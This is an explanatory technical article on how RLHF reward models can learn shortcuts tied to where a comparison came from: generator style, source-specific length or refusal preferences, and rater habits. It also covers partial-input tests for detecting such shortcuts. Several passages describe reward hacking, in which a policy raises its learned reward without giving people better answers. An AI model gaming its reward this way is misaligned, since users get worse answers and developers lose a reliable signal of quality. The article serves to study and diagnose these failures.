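# Reward models that learn where a comparison came from: how to detect it, repair it and check its effect on trained policies

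## What a reward model learns from, and what counts as a shortcut

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that should track how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that turned text predictors into chat assistants. Because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, developers collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. They then adjust a language model, called the policy, until its answers score well.

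Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons pooled from several datasets, which different teams collected for different purposes and which contain answers from many writers. The model can reach good accuracy by picking up traces of where a comparison came from and applying whatever superficial rule predicts the preferred answer in that source, while learning little about which answer is better.

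### From one comparison to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a preference pair contains at least a prompt, two responses and an annotation of which response won. By convention, the winner is called the "chosen" response and the loser the "rejected" one. The pair need not record why the response won, who judged it or what instructions the judge had.

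Most reward models turn pairs into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The probability that the chosen answer wins is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all pairs. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is about 0.37. With the two scores the other way round the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17, so training corrects that pair harder.

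Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. For the same reason, a source label that both answers share has no effect by itself. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The standard objective, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, is

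$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model, without changing the policy's weights. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark outside their reward model's training data. The result rose from 38.3 with a single answer per question to 46.4 with four to choose from.

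Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with a loss of the same shape:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ times the log-ratio replaces the score. A reward model can still be used earlier to make the pairs. It scores several sampled answers, and the top-scoring answer is labeled chosen and a lower-scoring one rejected. In discriminator-guided DPO, a variant Lambert mentions, a reward model labels new pairs during training. Any fault in the reward model's scores then carries over into the labels.

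All three uses select for high scores, which can make the score a less reliable measure of what it stands for. The result is reward hacking, where the policy's reward goes up but people do not get better answers. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting because an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas a policy that hacks its reward does improve at the measured task, but that task is not quite the intended one.

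Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. According to Lambert, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. Both halves came from the same collection, though, so a shortcut present in both would have raised both scores, and this test would have missed it.

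### Where the comparisons come from

Preference-700K is a typical public mixture. Zhang and colleagues trained a baseline model on 50,000 pairs drawn from it at random. They list eight components: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, SHP, HelpSteer, UltraInteract, Distilabel-Capybara and Distilabel-Orca. These cover chat, safety and reasoning.

Here, a source is the dataset a pair comes from, together with its prompts, raters, instructions and way of collecting answers. A generator is the person or model that wrote a particular answer. Four well-known sources show how much can vary. Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF at Anthropic. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the make-up of SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues created UltraFeedback (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng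 and colleagues, 2025) documents a later dataset in the HelpSteer series.

| Source | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, in live chats | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers, picking the more helpful answer or, in a separate set, the more harmful one |
| SHP | Reddit users, in 18 forums | Other Reddit users | Nobody directly: the label comes from comment scores and posting times |
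| UltraFeedback | Authors of six public instruction datasets | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4, scoring four aspects of each answer |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot users, from the WildChat and ShareGPT collections | 17 models, two different ones per prompt | Three to five human annotators per pair |

In SHP, a comment counts as the winner if it was posted later than the other comment and still ended up with a higher score. This sensibly corrects for early comments having longer to collect votes. But the voters had no instructions, and a vote can mean many things. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on several human preference sources, and the models trained on SHP did worse. The gap remained after both restricting the topics and removing duplicates.

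The models that generate the answers matter as much as the raters. Cui and colleagues worried that if one model's style always went with good answers, the style would predict the label. They therefore picked models of different sizes and training data from the same series, so that answers in a similar style would vary in quality. Some recent DPO datasets do the opposite. Lambert reports that for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, every chosen answer came from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. The thinking is that a wide gap between the answers teaches the policy more than the exact choice of models. However well this works for DPO, a reward model trained on such pairs could rank every pair correctly just by telling the two Qwen models apart.

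### What makes a rule a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data drawn the same way as the training data but fail on data drawn differently. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on test pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the shapes moved. Shape and position predicted the label equally well in training, so the data gave the network no reason to use shape instead of position.

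For reward models, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the label in the training data but does not follow from answer quality. It usually relies on a surface feature, such as length, formatting or a stock phrase, that can change without making the answer better or worse. Wang and colleagues point to a clear example in RewardBench, a popular test set for reward models. In its mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions put the final result in a typeset box and the rejected ones put it under an "Answer" heading, so a model could score well on these pairs without doing any arithmetic. Length in SHP is a less clear case. *Data Checklist* (2024), which measures how much usable information about the label a dataset contains, found that some of SHP's information lies only in the relative length of the two comments, and that some remains when length does not differ.

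The loss does not discourage this. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons from one source. A reward model that cannot tell the answers apart has an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Giving the longer answer an extra 0.85 points lowers the average loss to about 0.611, because the model then predicts that the longer answer wins with probability $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.7$. Training will teach the model to favor length in this way unless something else in the text already provides the same improvement, and length is easier to detect than a factual error.

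A model that uses a source shortcut first recognises where an example came from, then applies a rule that works for that source. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. A reward model can similarly recognise text that reads like Reddit or like a crowdworker's chat, then favour length in one and tidy formatting in the other. It can also recognise what generated each answer, which is a more direct shortcut because the two answers in a pair often have different authors.

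### Other reasons for the same pattern

In the source where longer answers win 70% of the time, the preference for length could have several explanations. A strong model may have written most of the long answers and a weak model most of the short ones, with raters responding to correctness. In that case, a reward model that scores length has learned a shortcut. Or the instructions may have asked for thorough answers, and the longer ones covered more, in which case the task in that source really was different. The raters may also just like long answers, padding included. That is a bias of their own, and a reward model that scores length predicts their choices accurately.

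Padding some answers with empty sentences and asking the raters to compare them again would help show whether they favor length itself, since only raters with that bias should start to prefer the padded version. Such checks cost money, and few datasets include them.

HH-RLHF combines two different labelling tasks. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in the helpfulness set, but the more harmful one in the red-teaming set, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anyone training a model for harmlessness therefore has to reverse the red-teaming choices. Bai and colleagues thought this setup had made it harder to train models that were both helpful and harmless. A reward model that scores a refusal differently in the two sets isn't necessarily using a shortcut, since the prompt usually shows whether the request is dangerous.

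Subtler differences are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues told the annotators of their code subset to check whether the code had enough comments, an instruction that isn't in the prompt or the answer. If another source of coding pairs had no such instruction, a reward model could fit both standards only by recognising the source. It would then be learning a real difference between the standards, but in the same way that it learns a source shortcut. Whether to keep that difference depends on which standard the developer wants the policy to follow.

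Studies also show bias in the raters. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken web links. Bai's team agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Habits also differ between groups of raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, tended to call one answer plainly better, while those from another, Translated, tended to rate the two answers as about equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors' training or easier prompts could be the cause. The prompt pool alone can't explain the difference, because the code prompts came from ShareGPT, as Translated's did, and still show the Scale AI pattern. Machine raters are biased too. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and answers like its own, and in UltraFeedback it is both the rater and one of the 17 generators. If a reward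 model trained on UltraFeedback gives GPT-4's style extra points, it could therefore be copying the rater's bias or using a generator shortcut, or the points could be partly deserved.

Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a reward model has learned real preferences or a shortcut. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on each of five human-feedback datasets and found that accuracy suffered on the others. They attributed this to differences in people's preferences between datasets. That seems right for the harmlessness data, because its model's scores shifted in the opposite direction from the rest, as expected when the criteria conflict. For the other four, shortcuts specific to each dataset would produce much the same drop in accuracy.

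A result from Cui and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. When they added SHP, Anthropic's helpfulness data and a summarisation dataset to UltraFeedback, accuracy on those three sources rose by 4.3 to 7.2 percentage points. Accuracy on WebGPT, which they had left out, went from 65.1% to 65.2%. They took this as a sign of how well UltraFeedback transfers by itself. The same pattern would appear if the added data had mostly taught the model rules that apply only within those sources, legitimate or not.

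### The order of work

It makes sense to test the data before training any reward model. A shortcut is available if a predictor given only the answers can predict the label, or if a classifier can identify the dataset or generator a text came from. Changing the surface features or apparent origin of answers and measuring the effect on the score then tests whether a particular reward model uses the shortcut. The next step is to measure accuracy on sources and generators absent from training, which shows how well the model generalises. Only after these tests is it clear whether to repair the comparisons, the training objective or the finished score. The trained policy needs its own check, because optimisation can amplify a small fault in the reward, while a large fault may do no harm if the policy never produces the answers that trigger it.

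## How the origin of a comparison can predict which answer won

The two answers in a preference pair share a source, and adding the same bonus to both scores can't change which is higher. So it isn't obvious how recognising the source could help a reward model predict which answer won.

### What cancels and what survives

It helps to split the score into parts. Suppose that for a pair from source $d$ the score has the form

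$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_d + (w + g_d)\, s(y).$$

Here $q$ is the part that tracks quality, and $s(y)$ measures some surface feature of the answer, such as its length. The offset $b_d$ is a bonus that every answer from source $d$ receives. The weight $w$ applies to the surface feature everywhere, while $g_d$ is a correction to that weight in source $d$ only. Subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's gives

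$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \Delta q + (w + g_d)\, \Delta s,$$

where $\Delta$ means chosen minus rejected. The offset has gone. The correction $g_d$ is still there, because it multiplies something that differs between the two answers.

Real reward models don't store these parts separately, but a neural network that reads the prompt and the answer together can let one change the effect of the other, so it can behave as if it had a $g_d$ for every source it recognises. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the same point about prompts in general in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. A prompt feature that simply adds to the reward drops out of the comparison, but they argue that prompts rarely work that way. In their example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the task affects which answer is better even though both answers have the same task. That dependence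 is legitimate, but a source-specific preference for length has the same mathematical form, so the equation cannot distinguish the two.

The origin of a pair can therefore predict the label in three ways. First, the two answers may come from different generators, so each generator's style is a surface feature on which they differ. A reward model can exploit this with an ordinary weight $w$ that is the same for every source. Second, the weight itself may change with the source, so a model has to identify the source to predict which surface feature wins there. Third, the source may reveal who rated the answers, and so what those raters tend to like.

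The training loss depends only on the total margin, which any combination of the terms can produce. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe this in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* by dividing the features a model extracts from an answer into spurious and generalisable ones. Training can lower the loss by widening the margin on the spurious features alone.

The problem is older than chat assistants. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports tests on simulated control tasks, including one where a robot has to scratch an itch. Rewards learned from 52,326 comparisons ranked unseen pairs about as well as the training pairs, but policies that maximised those rewards did very badly on the true reward. These policies also scored higher on the learned rewards than policies trained on the true reward did. The models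 could observe every feature on which the preferences depended, so missing information didn't cause the failure.

### Two writers in one pair

Suppose that model A wrote one answer to every prompt in a source, model B wrote the other, and raters chose A's answer 80% of the time. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer in A's style and 0 for one in B's. The best-fitting weight on $s$ is the log-odds of A winning, $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. A reward model using only $s$ with that weight gets 80% of the pairs right and lowers its average loss from 0.693 to 0.500, without using a source-specific correction or the meaning of either answer.

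In a second invented source, A is paired with model C and loses 70% of the time. The log-odds for C over A are $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. A reward model can fit both sources by giving B's style 0 points, A's 1.39 and C's 2.23, which amounts to ranking the models that wrote the answers. On an equal mix of the two sources, this ranking picks the winner 75% of the time. It also predicts that C would beat B in 90% of pairs, although the training data contdrains no such pair, and that prediction may well be correct. A reward model that only ranks writers could therefore appear to judge answers well when tested on new pairings of known models.

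The league table's errors are systematic. It always picks A over B, so it is wrong whenever raters preferred B's answer, perhaps because A had made a factual mistake. To predict these upsets, a reward model has to use the content of the answers. The table also has no entry for new writers.

Some of A's 1.39 points may be justified, since strong models usually win by writing better answers. But the points reflect A's average, and the reward model gives them to all of A's answers, good and bad. This problem gets worse when one source wins much more often than the other. In the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data, the larger Qwen model wrote every chosen answer, so its win rate is 100% and the log-odds are infinite. No finite score gap between the two styles minimises the loss, so a reward model trained on those pairs would keep widening the gap until something else stopped it.

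The same algebra appears in work on biased evaluators. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a model by Ferrara and colleagues in which each evaluator has a bias for or against the items of one group. The bias cancels only when both items in a comparison belong to the same group. If the groups are generators, a reward model can learn which generator to favour only from pairs whose answers come from different generators.

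Whether the origin of a comparison can predict the winner in this way depends on how a dataset pairs its answers. In PRISM, about 1,400 people chatted with language models and rated the replies. On the first turn of a conversation, they compared replies from several models, drawn from a pool of 21, but on later turns both replies came from the same model. Community Alignment, a related dataset, offers four replies per turn, all from one model. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that the identity of the generator was the strongest determinant of its reward models' performance on PRISM.

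### The source as a switch for length

Even when both answers come from one writer, the source can matter through $g_d$. Length is the simplest example because it is easy to measure and its advantage varies between datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the longer answer was chosen in six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The lengths below are averages in tokens (words or pieces of words). The last column adds the log-odds of the longer answer winning, which is the weight a reward model would learn if its only input were which answer was longer.

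| Dataset | Kind | Prompt length | Chosen answer's length | Chosen answer is longer | Weight on being longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (from HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | 162 | 56 | 59% | +0.36 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Helpfulness | 565 | 389 | 56% | +0.24 |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 182 | 275 | 56% | +0.24 |
| Anthropic Harmless (from HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | 149 | 38 | 43% | −0.28 |
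| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 61 | 82 | 38% | −0.49 |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 137 | 47 | 34% | −0.66 |

Suppose a developer mixes Anthropic Helpful and RAIL in equal parts. Leaving aside pairs of equal length, three simple rules would do as follows.

| Rule | Anthropic Helpful | RAIL | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 59% | 34% | 46.5% |
| Pick the shorter answer | 41% | 66% | 53.5% |
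| Pick the longer in Anthropic Helpful, the shorter in RAIL | 59% | 66% | 62.5% |

Length barely predicts the label in the pooled data. A reward model with one length weight for both sources would learn about −0.14, which is far too weak for RAIL and has the wrong sign for Anthropic Helpful. Its loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.691. With separate weights of +0.36 for Anthropic Helpful and −0.66 for RAIL, the loss falls to 0.659, roughly fourteen times the improvement. A developer who checked the pooled data for a length bias would find little, even though length and source together correctly predict the label in five out of eight pairs.

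In the notation above, $w$ could be −0.15 and $g_d$ about +0.51 for Anthropic Helpful and −0.51 for RAIL. Only the sum of $w$ and $g_d$ for each source is fixed, so other splits would work equally well. The reward model can apply these values without a source label, but it needs a clue in the text that separates the two sources. The prompts may provide many such clues.

However, these two datasets differ more than any other pair in the table, and knowing the source helps less in most other combinations. In all three helpfulness sets, the longer answer wins more often. In an equal mix of the three, always picking the longer answer is right 57% of the time, and a rule that knows the source does no better because it makes the same choices. Knowing the source would let a model adjust its confidence for each set, but that lowers the loss by only about 0.0004. The harmlessness sets all favour the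 shorter answer, so a source-aware rule would again make the same choices as a source-blind one.

On an equal mix of all six datasets, picking the shorter answer scores 52.3% and a source-aware rule scores 59.3%. A rule that knew only whether a pair was about helpfulness or harmlessness would also score 59.3%. This confirms that the gain comes from knowing the type of task, and that also knowing the dataset's name doesn't improve a choice based on length.

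That makes it harder to call the switch a fault, because the two tasks may rightly reward different lengths. A good reply to a dangerous request is often a brief refusal, while a practical question can need a fuller answer. A reward model that gives short answers to dangerous requests higher scores may have learned to reward refusals, which is sensible, or it may have learned to reward brevity whenever a prompt sounds dangerous. The two rules would often agree on these datasets, but they would differ when a long refusal is compared with a short set of harmful instructions.

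Le and colleagues compiled these figures as background to experiments in which reward models trained on one dataset lost accuracy on others. They point out that the prompts, the origin of the answers and the labelling policies all change together from one dataset to the next, so the figures can't isolate a cause. The table shows that a length switch would help predict the winning answer in some mixtures, but it doesn't show whether any particular reward model has one.

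### Features that change sign

The value of features other than length also depends on the dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen features across five datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, the Reddit comparisons of SHP, and LMArena, which collects votes on chatbots' answers. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. A language model then judged which answer showed more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They used these judgments to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

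Several features helped answers win in some datasets and hurt them in others. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the most damaging of the features compared in PRISM. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while Community Alignment's raters disliked them. Length was held constant, so it can't explain these differences.

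The datasets conflicted most sharply on safety. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. Movva and colleagues found that many of the losing answers in the strongest LMArena examples had correctly refused toxic requests. A reward model trained on both datasets with a single weight for refusals would have to compromise between them. It could fit both better by inferring which dataset a prompt came from, but it might then reward refusal or compliance depending on whether a request was phrased like one from LMArena.

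These reversals are stronger evidence of source-specific rules than the length table is, because the datasets involved all contain general conversation. But they don't prove that the rules are shortcuts, since a joke may be a better reply on a forum than in a chat with an assistant. The risk is that a reward model will apply the forum's rule to anyone who writes casually. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets with conflicting preferences may cancel those preferences out or affect a language model in unexpected ways.

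A weight can affect a comparison only if its feature differs between the two answers, and how a team generates the answers largely determines which features differ. PRISM and Community Alignment both told people to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew its answers independently from many models, with settings that made the output more random, and the answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, and those differ more in topic and content. A reward model could learn a rule about refusals much more easily from PRISM than from Community Alignment, where $\Delta s$ for refusals would usually be close to zero.

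### What the source gives away about the raters

In many datasets, the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, so a prompt carries information about its judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a pool of medical experts and lay users. The experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model that is given only the text could learn that jargon is good whenever the question is specialised. A patient who asked a specialised question would then get an answer suited to a doctor.

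Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a real case of the same structure with HH-RLHF, whose helpfulness and red-teaming sets differ in both the type of prompt and the standard of judgement. The two always change together, so the data can't show which one a label depends on. To separate them, they used an existing version of the dataset that adds synthetic labels for the opposite standard, so each pair is labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They then built six training sets, ranging from one where prompt type and standard always matched, as in the original data, to one where they matched half the time, as they would by chance.

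The reward models in this experiment received the standard as an explicit input. Even so, when prompt type and standard always matched in training, all three designs scored just below 55% accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. Accuracy on those pairs rose as the training data included more of them. The synthetic labels are a limitation, since people asked to apply the opposite standard might have chosen differently. But the low accuracy is what one would expect if the models had used prompt type as a stand-in for the standard.

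Recruitment can leave a similar pattern in the data. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

This kind of explanation is easy to overdo. In Community Alignment, stressing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. The raters' politics don't readily explain this, since 75% of them placed themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the raters were penalising irrelevance, because sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, and then give a low score to a good answer when the user had asked about it.

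### The offset that training leaves free

The offset $b_d$ cancels in every comparison above, so the loss does not determine it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any amount $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt gives a different reward model with the same loss. A source bonus is one such amount whenever the prompt reveals the source.

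For many uses this is harmless. Best-of-n sampling compares answers to one prompt, so a bonus they all share can't change which one wins. In reinforcement learning, the bonus raises the average reward for a prompt by the same amount whatever the policy writes, so the best policy stays the same.

It does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer might score a large pool of answers and keep those above a threshold as training data. If answers to Reddit-like prompts carry an extra two points, the selection will fill up with Reddit, however good the rest of the pool is. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into a related problem when combining several reward models. If each model has its own offset for a prompt, the lowest or the middle score among them means nothing. Their remedy adds a small penalty to the loss,

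$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r)\big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty draws the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero and so gives all the models a common reference point. Models that learn from ratings of single answers don't have the problem, because a rating fixes the level of the score as well as the differences.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much the scores of released reward models vary from prompt to prompt. On HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six models' scores, but essentially none of the variation in human ratings of the same answers. For each model, they also set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the original HelpSteer dataset. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five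 of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the two datasets took their answers from different sources. Even so, a threshold chosen on one source can't be trusted on another.

Subtracting each prompt's average score, the obvious repair, made the selected answers less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the averages from separately generated answers, then used the adjusted scores to select the top 30% of the original HelpSteer pool again. Three of the models had trained only on pairs, which left their offsets unconstrained, and two of those three lost the most. Apparently the offsets contained useful information anyway. One plausible reason is that a network which learns to reward clear, relevant answers within pairs will also give higher scores to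 prompts whose answers are all clear and relevant. The human ratings in HelpSteer, unlike those in HelpSteer2, vary from prompt to prompt, so the offsets could track that variation.

Comparisons can also be made between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, and shows that under simple assumptions about the scores, comparisons across prompts give more reliable labels because the answers tend to differ more in quality. Such pairs would also determine the offsets. But if the two prompts came from different sources, $b_d$ would no longer cancel, and a reward model could predict the label from the sources alone whenever one source's answers usually won.

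## Predicting the label from part of the input

A preference label should depend on how well each answer meets the prompt. A partial-input test hides something a judge would need, such as the prompt, and trains a new predictor on the rest. If the predictor still picks the winner more often than chance, the visible part contains clues to the label, and a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn them. The test needs only the data, so developers can run it before they train a reward model.

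### The original test, on pairs of sentences

Researchers developed the test for natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a sentence called the premise and classifies a second sentence, the hypothesis, as entailment if it must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, or neutral if it could be either. Crowdworkers built SNLI, a Stanford dataset of 570,000 such pairs, by reading photo captions and writing one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

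Whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption depends on the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) nevertheless trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only its words and two-word sequences. They tested the classifier on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more kinds of writing.

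| Test set | Always guessing the commonest label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. For entailments, which had to be certainly true, they generalised, so a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, which only had to be possible, they added details such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, since their worked example of an entailment was a sentence about animals outdoors. Length was also a clue, as half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

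Reading a sample of the data would not have exposed the problem, because each word that predicts the label is rare. "Nobody" appears in only 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions, but Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that 99.7% of the SNLI hypotheses containing it were contradictions. They sensibly ignored phrases with fewer than 50 occurrences, since a phrase that occurs once always predicts its label perfectly.

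In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with the largest gain, 35 percentage points, on SNLI. On the other four, it gave every example the most common label. Writing sentences to fit a label seems to make the leak worse, but it isn't the only cause. On SPR, which researchers had converted automatically from another task, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a system that read both sentences.

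In most preference datasets, raters choose the label after someone has written the answers, so the writers can't tailor their text to it. In the pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, as in SNLI, the label was fixed before the text was written, because the larger Qwen model always wrote the chosen answer.

### Learning the annotator

The closest precedent for a source shortcut is *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which studied MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A small number of crowdworkers had written most of the examples in these datasets, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

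They first gave BERT, a language model, each example along with the ID of the person who wrote it. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. They then removed the IDs and trained BERT to identify the writer from the text. It recognised the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers well, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). On MultiNLI the scores stayed below 0.5.

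Knowing the writer therefore helped, and the text often revealed who it was. To test whether this affected accuracy on new writers, Geva and colleagues held out small groups of crowdworkers and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on held-out writers only because those writers' questions were harder. They moved 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If difficulty were the cause, such a small change should have made little difference. But accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points for the top five writers in both question-answering datasets, which suggests that the model had lacked familiarity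 with the writer. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model was more robust there because MultiNLI is larger and has a more even spread of writers. It has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, compared with 84 writers and about 5,500 examples for OpenBookQA.

Sources in a preference mixture differ from each other in more ways than crowdworkers do, so a source should be easier to recognise than a crowdworker. Recognising the source may not help to predict the label, but the experiment with writer IDs offers a way to measure whether it does.

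### What a result does and doesn't prove

A strong partial-input result doesn't show that models trained on the full input ignore the rest. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three standard models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

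In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the premise. They took examples that a model could label from the hypothesis, or from simple word patterns, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is in a lush green field, and in the edited premise the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the old label and get every edited example wrong.

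A full-input model, RoBERTa, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, so it clearly used the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and it scored only 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment, so it probably still relied partly on the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a successful partial-input test as a warning that a model might be ignoring context, so the model itself still needs to be tested. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how models judge the failures of AI agents, also distinguishes between showing that a clue exists and showing that a model uses it.

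A failed test is just as easy to misread. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the two words together determined the label, so a model given just one sentence learns nothing from the codes. A model given both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

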